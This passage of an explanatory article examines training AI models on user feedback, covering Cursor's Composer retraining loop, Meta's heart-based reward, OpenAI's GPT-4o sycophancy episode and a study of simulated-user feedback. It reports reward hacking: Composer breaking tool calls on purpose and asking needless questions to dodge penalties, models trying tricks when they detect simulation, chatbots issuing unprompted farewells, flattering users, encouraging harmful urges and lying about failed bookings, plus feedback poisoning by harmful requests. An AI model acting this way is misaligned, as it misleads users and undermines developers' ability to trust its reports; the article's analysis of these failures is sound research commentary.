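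SDPO uses the raw message, while OpenClaw-RL uses a summary of it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) offers some evidence for the summary. In its experiments on task-completing agents, a teacher with only the next observation did 4.5 points worse than one that also had a diagnosis of the step and the final outcome. Most of the benefit came from the diagnosis. But summaries can be bad too, so Wang and colleagues generate three and use the one that brings the teacher's token probabilities closest to the policy's. When the summary was chosen at random, the combined method did no better than votes alone.

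### Simulated students and teachers

The personalization tests had no human users. Qwen3-32B played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used OpenClaw to do homework, grade it and comment on it. The student disliked replies that looked AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the model's first reply met the user's preferences three times in a row. The averages are for the three users over five runs:

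| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored notes about the user, no training (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints worked better than either alone. Hints alone did worst, probably because many messages contain no usable correction. Training a separate model for each user worked no faster than storing notes, though notes take up space in every prompt.

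The tested preferences, such as a minimum length or a friendly phrase, were easy to state and check. Real users often want things that are harder to put into words, and they change their minds. The tests also didn't measure side effects. In one example, the model's comment changed from "Correct answer: 189 hours." to several sentences of praise and emojis. This teacher wanted that, but in another setting it would look like sycophancy.

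Of the three methods, OpenClaw-RL most clearly lets a reply raise its score by influencing the user's next message, because the vote goes up whenever that message sounds satisfied. The simulated student is told to declare the homework done as soon as the assistant says it has written the file, and doesn't check, so a false claim to have written it would get the same response as a true one. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the model learned to make such false claims.

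Users who give up politely cause the same problem. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from users during deployment, suggests predicting what users do instead of relying on what they say. If a customer says "thanks anyway" and buys nothing, the lack of a purchase is the clearer signal. The proposal is untested over long periods, and actions can mislead too.

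For tasks that a program can check, Wang and colleagues add the votes to the result of the check, much as Zhao and colleagues did, so a positive follow-up message can't fully make up for failing the task. Most ordinary conversations have no such check.

### When the user wants something harmful

Suppose a user asks for a message to frighten an ex-partner. The assistant writes a polite note, and the user answers, "No, scarier." All three methods treat this reply as a sign that the polite note was wrong, but they differ in what stops the frightening version from becoming the training target.

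RLHI has the most protection. The prompt for revising replies tells Llama to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", and the reward model can reject a revision that it scores lower than the original. Either step could fail, because the first relies on a small model to recognize the harm, and the reward model's score takes into account a profile of what the user likes.

SDPO's prompt has no safety instruction. If the model's earlier safety training holds, the hindsight distribution will still favour a polite note or a refusal. If the user's message sways the model, the polite words become less likely, and later users may get a more threatening note without having to insist. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt but didn't test this.

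OpenClaw-RL's judge is instructed to treat any request for a change as negative feedback, so it would give the polite note −1, and its hint might be to make the message more threatening. Neither of the judge's prompts mentions safety. When several people share a model, one person's hints also change the replies the others get. Wang and colleagues warn that malicious feedback could poison a model trained this way, and call for stronger filtering. The risk is more pressing for companies that already train on live users, as Cursor does with its coding agent.

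*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a method for coding assistants that could serve as a filter. A judge labels each user reaction as positive or negative and separately labels whether the user's verdict was fair, quoting words from the message as evidence. If the assistant followed its instructions and the user complained anyway, the judge marks the reaction as negative but unreasonable. Developers could leave such cases out of training. This would help with mistaken or unfair complaints, but the person who wrote "No, scarier" has a fair complaint in one sense, because the assistant didn't write what they asked for. Developers would need a separate label for harm to catch that case.

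## Cursor: retraining a coding agent every few hours on user responses

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The agent can run on Composer, Cursor's own model, which reads files, edits code and runs commands to do what the user asked. Cursor trains Composer on responses from real users, whereas Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL on three simulated ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases an updated Composer as often as every five hours.

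Cursor does most of Composer's reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, where software can run the code and check the result. But a simulation also needs a user to give instructions and react to the work, and Jackson and colleagues find people much harder to simulate than computers. Training on live use avoids having to simulate the user.

### Tab, the forerunner

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that predicts the user's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

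$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

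### The five-hour loop

Composer's training repeats these steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training software works out how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, which include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
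5. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the retraining loop can be short. Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes to the code, so the rewards are not based purely on the user's next message.

### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor's reason for hurrying comes from the *policy gradient*, the formula that tells the trainer how to change the weights θ to raise the average reward:

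$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;R(s,a)\big]$$

Here s is the situation, a is what the model did and R is the reward. The average is over actions sampled from the current policy. After one update, the logged actions come from the previous policy, so the formula no longer strictly applies to them.

Jackson and colleagues warn that training on stale data could overcorrect a behaviour. Suppose that 20% of replies contain long explanations that annoy users and score −1, while all other replies score 0. Training cuts the share to 1%. A fresh batch then contains only 1% long explanations, so the pressure against them fades. The old log still contains 20%, so training on it pushes about 20 times as hard against them. The model may then stop explaining things even to people who want an explanation.

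Fresh data is still noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides some of Cursor's infrastructure, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a simulation can let the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. The trainer can then tell a bad attempt from a hard task. The model attempts a live request only once, and a complaint about it may reflect a bad edit, an impossible request or an irritable user, so the trainer needs a large batch to average these out.

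Meeting both requirements is expensive. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that each live update has to be very large and that expensive chips sit idle while Cursor waits for data. He also says that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback.

### The test on Composer 1.5

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test on Auto users and reported three changes:

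| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three moved in the right direction, but Jackson and colleagues don't report starting rates, sample sizes, margins of error or how long the test ran. The percentages are probably relative changes, though the paper doesn't specify. If 10% of replies had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to about 9.7%, and Cursor would need roughly 70,000 replies in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. A company with Cursor's traffic can collect that many, so the result may well be solid, but outsiders can't check it.

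Cassano says that Cursor looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, but he declined to describe the reward signal itself. Nothing published gives the weight of each signal or explains how Cursor detects dissatisfaction during training.

Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* gives a partial answer. It describes how Cursor evaluates its *harness*, the software that supplies the model with context and runs its tools. Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes still in the codebase after fixed periods, and has a language model read users' responses for signs of satisfaction. Cursor counts a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in a *stack trace* (the error report that a crashed program prints) as a failure. Heule and Katz don't say whether Composer's rewards use the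 same measures.

If they do, the A/B test partly measured how well Composer had learned to raise its own reward. Even without that overlap, the first measure can improve when the edits don't. Suppose Composer edits code for 100 requests. Eighty are easy, and users keep 90% of those edits. Twenty are risky, and users keep 40%, so they keep 80% overall. If Composer then asks a question in place of half the risky edits, the rate rises to about 84%, although users keep only 76 edits instead of 80. Composer did at some point learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran the test before or after fixing this.

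### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a successful task scores 1 and a failed one −1, and that Composer would succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The average rewards are:

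| What Composer does | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Sends a broken tool call, which Cursor discards | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a broken tool call, which Cursor scores as a failure | −1 | −1 |

On easy tasks, an honest attempt earns more reward than a broken call. On hard tasks, failed attempts make the model less likely to try honestly, while broken calls carry no penalty, so their share grows. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke its calls deliberately, but these training updates would produce the same behaviour without anything like a plan.

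Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, as in the last row, which makes an attempt the better choice on both kinds of task. Cursor doesn't explain in the post how it found the problem.

### Questions in place of edits

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edits to penalize. This hack was harder to spot because the behaviour is often good. An agent should ask what the user means if a request is ambiguous, and it shouldn't rewrite code when someone only wanted an answer. BlenderBot's reranked replies also asked more questions, but they did so because questions helped to draw an answer.

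Tab's reward also gives a score of 0 for not acting, so that score isn't a mistake in itself. Under Tab's reward, showing nothing scores better on average only when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues say that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward function, and that without intervention the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply.

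They don't explain the quirk. One design that would have this effect scores each edit against the average edit and gives a question 0. Suppose Composer faces five kinds of task, equally common, with success rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%:

| Round | Tasks that Composer still edits | Average success | Tasks where an edit scores below a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | 30%, 10% |
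| 2 | 90%, 70%, 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 90%, 70% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | None |

Each time Composer stops making its worst edits, the average rises and the next-worst edits fall below it. After three rounds, it edits code for only one kind of task in five. This mechanism is a guess, but it shows how a reasonable-looking rule can keep rewarding caution past the point where it is useful.

Cursor's engineers were monitoring the share of replies that contained edits, noticed it falling, and changed the reward function to stabilize it. They haven't published the new function.

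### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw at any step from recording users' behaviour to computing the reward. But they argue that such hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

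There is some support for this. Cassano says that models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Live training has no simulated environment to detect. Simulated tasks can also contain answers that aren't there when a user asks for a new feature. Cursor made some of its practice tasks by deleting a feature from a codebase and asking the model to rebuild it, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the model recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

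But the two published hacks are poor evidence for the claim. Users could see both behaviours, since a broken tool call gets no work done and a needless question is annoying. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, so users' annoyance couldn't count against them. Engineers noticed the needless questions through a falling statistic, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints. A user's objection helps only if it affects the reward or reaches someone who is looking for it. Hacks in simulation are also easier to catch than the argument suggests, since Cursor found the cache trick with automated monitoring tools.

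Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

How much protection users provide depends on what they can see, and when:

| Failure | When the user finds out | Likely effect on a reward from user responses |
|---|---|---|
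| The program crashes on launch | Within minutes | The user complains, and the reward falls |
| Composer asks a needless question | At once | The reward falls if Cursor counts the annoyance |
| A report is wrong only at the end of the month | Weeks later | None, because training has moved on |
| The code has a security hole | Perhaps never | The reward rises if the user keeps the code |
| Composer rewrites a failing test so that it always passes | Perhaps never | The reward rises if the user is pleased that the test passes |

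In the last two rows, training on users' responses would make the failure more common. The stack-trace signal has the same weakness. Suppose users ask for a script to import customer records, and 30% of them have a file with a malformed record. If a stack trace scores −1 and the user moving on scores 1, a script that stops at the malformed record and prints a stack trace averages 0.4. A script that silently skips malformed records averages 1, but some users lose data without knowing it. In experiments with simulated users, models have similarly learned to lie about tool failures that the user couldn't see. Cursor hasn't reported whether Composer learned anything like this, and the A/B test wouldn't have detected it.

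Tracking for longer whether edits survive would catch some delayed failures, because people rewrite code when they discover a bug. But retraining every five hours leaves no time to wait for a bug that takes a week to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since the user would be judging finished work. The feedback would still not reflect anything the user can't see.

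The tests before each release are better at catching hidden failures, because a grader can inspect code that a user never reads. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that CursorBench uses AI agents as graders and that the company also evaluates code quality and how the agent interacts with people. He values live tests for catching code that satisfies a grader but that developers find worse to work with. Cursor tracks several measures and checks whether they move in the same direction, so a trick that raises only one is less likely to pass as an improvement.

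The release tests could also miss a slow decline, because Cursor looks for *significant* regressions. A loss of 0.1 points per release would be too small to distinguish from noise, but after 100 releases, or about three weeks at full speed, it would add up to 10 points. Comparing each version with one from a month earlier would reveal the decline, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

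### Later models and outside checks

Cursor's later accounts contain little about live training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in the same month as the post on real-time training, describes reinforcement learning in simulated environments, with extra rewards for communication and coding style and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. The team also watched for new bad habits during this training. At one point the model started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used the terminal for everything. Cursor now also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question, which should help catch any return of the second hack.

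Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. Cursor attributes the gain to large-scale simulated training and further pretraining on code. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top".

For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a method much like OpenClaw-RL's hints. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint is a list of the available tools. The method penalizes that specific call, even in a session with hundreds of calls, whereas a single reward at the end of the session barely penalizes it. Cursor describes using the method for bad tool calls, coding style and communication, but doesn't mention hints from users.

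Cursor has continued to train on user data. It says that Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceXAI, was trained on trillions of tokens that include developers' interactions with agents, but it does not say whether users' reactions served as rewards. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

No independent check of the live-training results appears to exist. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes CursorBench scores but takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard. The closest outside evidence is that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. The ranking shows that the model codes well, but it can't separate what the model learned from live users from what it learned in simulation.

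## Reaction buttons at Meta and OpenAI

Cursor has to infer from behaviour whether users like Composer's work, but many chatbots also let users tell the developer directly, with a heart or a thumbs-up. These reactions are explicit feedback, not next-message rewards, but developers can train on them in much the same way. The reaction to a reply becomes that reply's score, and nothing later in the conversation affects it. Meta and OpenAI have both described training on reactions from chatbots that millions of people use. Both chatbots learned to please people in ways their developers didn't want.

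### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, leave a heart on about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal after comparing how well different first-day reactions predicted *retention*, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after the first day of use. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who already like a chatbot probably both leave more hearts and come back more. A 10-point difference is also about 100 times the average share of replies that get a heart.

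The reward model was trained on a million replies, of which 100,000 had hearts. At the usual rate, Meta would need about 100 million replies to collect that many hearts. The model takes up to ten turns of conversation and the reply, then predicts whether the reply will get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scores the first higher 85% of the time.

Some of that accuracy probably comes from the type of conversation rather than the reply. Hearts are most common when people are bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. A model that only detected such conversations would do better than chance, but it couldn't identify the better of two replies to the same person.

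Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to compare replies from labels on unrelated conversations. They took a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen between two replies, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if people had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. But hearts are harder to learn from, because the type of conversation partly predicts whether a reply gets one. In this test, the random selection made every conversation equally likely to be labelled 1 or 0, so the model could learn only from the reply.

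The reward model gave its highest scores to warm, empathetic replies, many of them farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely react with a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, and Han and colleagues left the data mostly unfiltered and used a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

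### Mixing hearts with helpfulness and safety

They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using three reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on annotators' choices between pairs of replies, the safety model was trained on annotators' judgments of harmful replies, and the third model predicted heart reactions. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For every prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and trained on the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

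The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. They then put all three online, with about a million prompts for each:

| Measure | Hearts 0 | Hearts 0.1 | Hearts 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
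| Safety violations (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Refusals of acceptable requests (%) | 14.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Replies containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The 28% rise is well outside its margin of error of about 9 points. The 9.7% rise has a similar margin, so the true gain could be close to zero. The baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the most heavily trained version received 1,280.

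This experiment also tests the reward model on chatbots trained to raise its score, which the 0.95 correlation with live hearts didn't cover. The average score rose by 18% for the middle version and 33% for the last, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model ranked the versions correctly and overstated both gains, though the margins of error are wide enough that the overstatement may be due to chance.

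Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward model's score don't mean much, because its zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores do. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the last version's reply to the baseline's about 44% of the time, and the middle version's about 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. These losses are modest, but Han and colleagues claim in the introduction "up to a 28% increase" in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", and the version with 28% more hearts lost the most helpfulness.

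Safety violations rose by about 1.4 points in both versions trained on hearts, even though one gave hearts three times the weight of the other. The safety reward therefore seems to have offset most of the bias against refusals. The researchers don't say how many test prompts they used, so it's hard to know whether even this small rise is real.

### "Bye! Sending love!"

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as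 many follow-up questions as the baseline.

BlenderBot's reranked replies had the opposite problem. Labels that depended on the user writing back favoured questions, while hearts, which tend to come at the end of a conversation, favoured farewells. In each case, the reward model learned a feature of the moment when people give the signal. A good conversation leads to both a friendly goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye earlier doesn't make the conversation good.

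Han and colleagues suspect that this reward hacking raised short-term approval but reduced long-term engagement. Comparing retention between the three groups would have tested both this suspicion and their reason for choosing hearts, but they report only the change in hearts.

The helpfulness reward did little to stop the farewells, partly because each reward model had its own prompts. The helpfulness model didn't score the replies that were scored for hearts, and could affect them only indirectly, by training the same chatbot on other prompts. Han and colleagues propose counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow "bye" when someone is leaving and penalize it otherwise, but they hadn't tried this. Instead, they lowered the weight on hearts. The middle version still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, although not repeatedly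 to the same person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

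OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, it attributed the failure to too much focus on "short-term feedback". It also mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one of the signals it uses to shape its models.

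OpenAI's second account is more detailed and gives more causes. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of them was an additional reward computed from thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

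Changes that are harmless separately can together make a model more flattering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one. A thumbs reward that favours the flattering reply by 0.6, or some other change that favours it by 0.5, would alone leave the honest reply ahead. With both changes, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.1, and training makes it more probable. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

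In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler account, teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights or the results of training the same model without the thumbs reward. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

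OpenAI had run four kinds of checks before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users, with no test for sycophancy that could block a release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |

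The A/B test measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. It was a poor check on this change because a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day. So retention, which defenders of engagement metrics might prefer to conversation length, didn't reveal the problem either.

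The testers may have liked the model because flattery is pleasant at first but tiresome over many replies. Most people may also never have minded the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and an average over all users can stay high while a minority is appalled or harmed.

The expert testers gave the best warning, but the two sources differ on how explicit it was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results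 from users and has since called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it decides on releases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try models early.

Restoring the earlier version, from late March, didn't solve the whole problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose March's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but nothing published shows how far training on reactions contributed to them.

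### What the separate rewards could catch

Meta's researchers could see how hearts affected the model because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, and one had a weight of zero. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its changes separately and then released them together.

If the researchers had looked only at reactions, Meta's live test would have misled the company, as OpenAI's test misled OpenAI. The version that kept saying goodbye got the most hearts. The fall in its helpfulness score and the researchers' own reading of its replies counted against it. People at OpenAI also read replies and were uneasy, but the company gave their opinion less weight than the numbers.

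Meta's experiment doesn't show that separate rewards for helpfulness and safety would have prevented OpenAI's problem, because none of the published measures covers sycophancy, such as praise for a bad business idea. The measures show that the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and that the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heart model couldn't have reliably discouraged sycophancy, since it was poor at recognizing false answers. Sycophancy is also harder to find than the farewells, which Meta could measure by counting the word "bye".

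OpenAI says its primary reward limited sycophancy. The helpfulness reward might have done the same if annotators penalized sycophantic replies, but annotators can also prefer replies that agree with them.

### Reactions in later models

OpenAI kept using user feedback. In August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without saying how, and that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the company was under severe competitive pressure, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

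In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he wanted "better use of user signals". The Journal's story, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), also describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. In passages quoted on the blog ziyunli, people involved say the company learned from users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT displayed side by side millions of times a day. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization" internally. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

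When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom complained that the model's successor didn't understand them in the same way. The reactions that OpenAI trained on may therefore have accurately recorded what these people wanted. Even with better measurement, the company would still have to decide whether to give it to them.

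User reactions can also help train the system that chooses which model replies. In ChatGPT, this *router* decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers a message. OpenAI says it continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models and which replies they prefer, along with measured correctness. The router doesn't write the replies, but it could learn to choose the more flattering model.

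Developers can also use user reports to choose which conversations to test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The users' complaints only select the conversations, so pleasing the user doesn't improve the score. But if the flagged errors came from GPT-5.3 Instant, part of the improvement would be an artefact of selecting conversations in which that model did unusually badly.

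Meta has become more cautious about rewarding reactions directly, at least in one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict five signals, including hearts, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It ended up using only the predictions for thumbs-ups and continued conversation, and only to select example replies for the chatbot to imitate. The main reward came from annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and it considers how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning an open question.

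Annotators' rankings didn't prevent over-optimization. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% on those from internal testers. In the live test, the number of people engaging with the characters hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

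*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude.ai, shows more clearly which way thumbs data errs. It looks for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when that potential was moderate or severe. This is only a correlation, and people may want to defer to an assistant on some decisions. But a developer who rewarded those thumbs-ups would be training the assistant to have more such conversations.

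## Simulated users: manipulation learned from user feedback

OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update changed several things at once, but an earlier experiment had isolated the effect of user reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. Within a few rounds, chatbots that had started out safe were encouraging drug use and lying about failed bookings.

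Each simulated user judged a reply right after reading it, before its consequences were clear, as real users do when they write their next message. The reward itself was not computed from a next message.

### The training loop

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had five steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot talked to thousands of simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had written a different opening situation for each.
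2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was another copy of Llama in most settings.
3. The researchers averaged the ratings within each conversation. They labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs.
4. They trained the chatbot with KTO, which makes the replies in the first group more probable and those in the second group less probable.
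5. The new version started the next round.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest average rating, reasoning that a company would choose it.

The third step helps explain how a safe chatbot can learn to do things it almost never does. Because the labels depend on rank, every round produces thumbs-ups, even if no reply pleased anyone much. In the first round, the top-ranked replies might just be those that warn against smoking a little more gently than the rest. Suppose the indulgence of replies follows a bell curve. The top sixteenth then average about two standard deviations above the mean. If each round moved the chatbot's average by only half a standard deviation, and the spread stayed the same, then after ten rounds the typical reply would be as indulgent as one the original chatbot wrote once in 3.5 million tries.

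Williams and colleagues also tried training the chatbot only to imitate the best conversations. The results were similar, but the training was slower and less reliable. They argue that imperfect feedback causes the manipulation, whatever the training method.

### Four settings

The researchers chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | Exchanges | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
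|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | 2 | No mention of errors, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success, put the user off booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on risky actions | 2 | Any reply after the user has taken the risk and enjoyed it | To play down the risks |
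| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree, however extreme the view |

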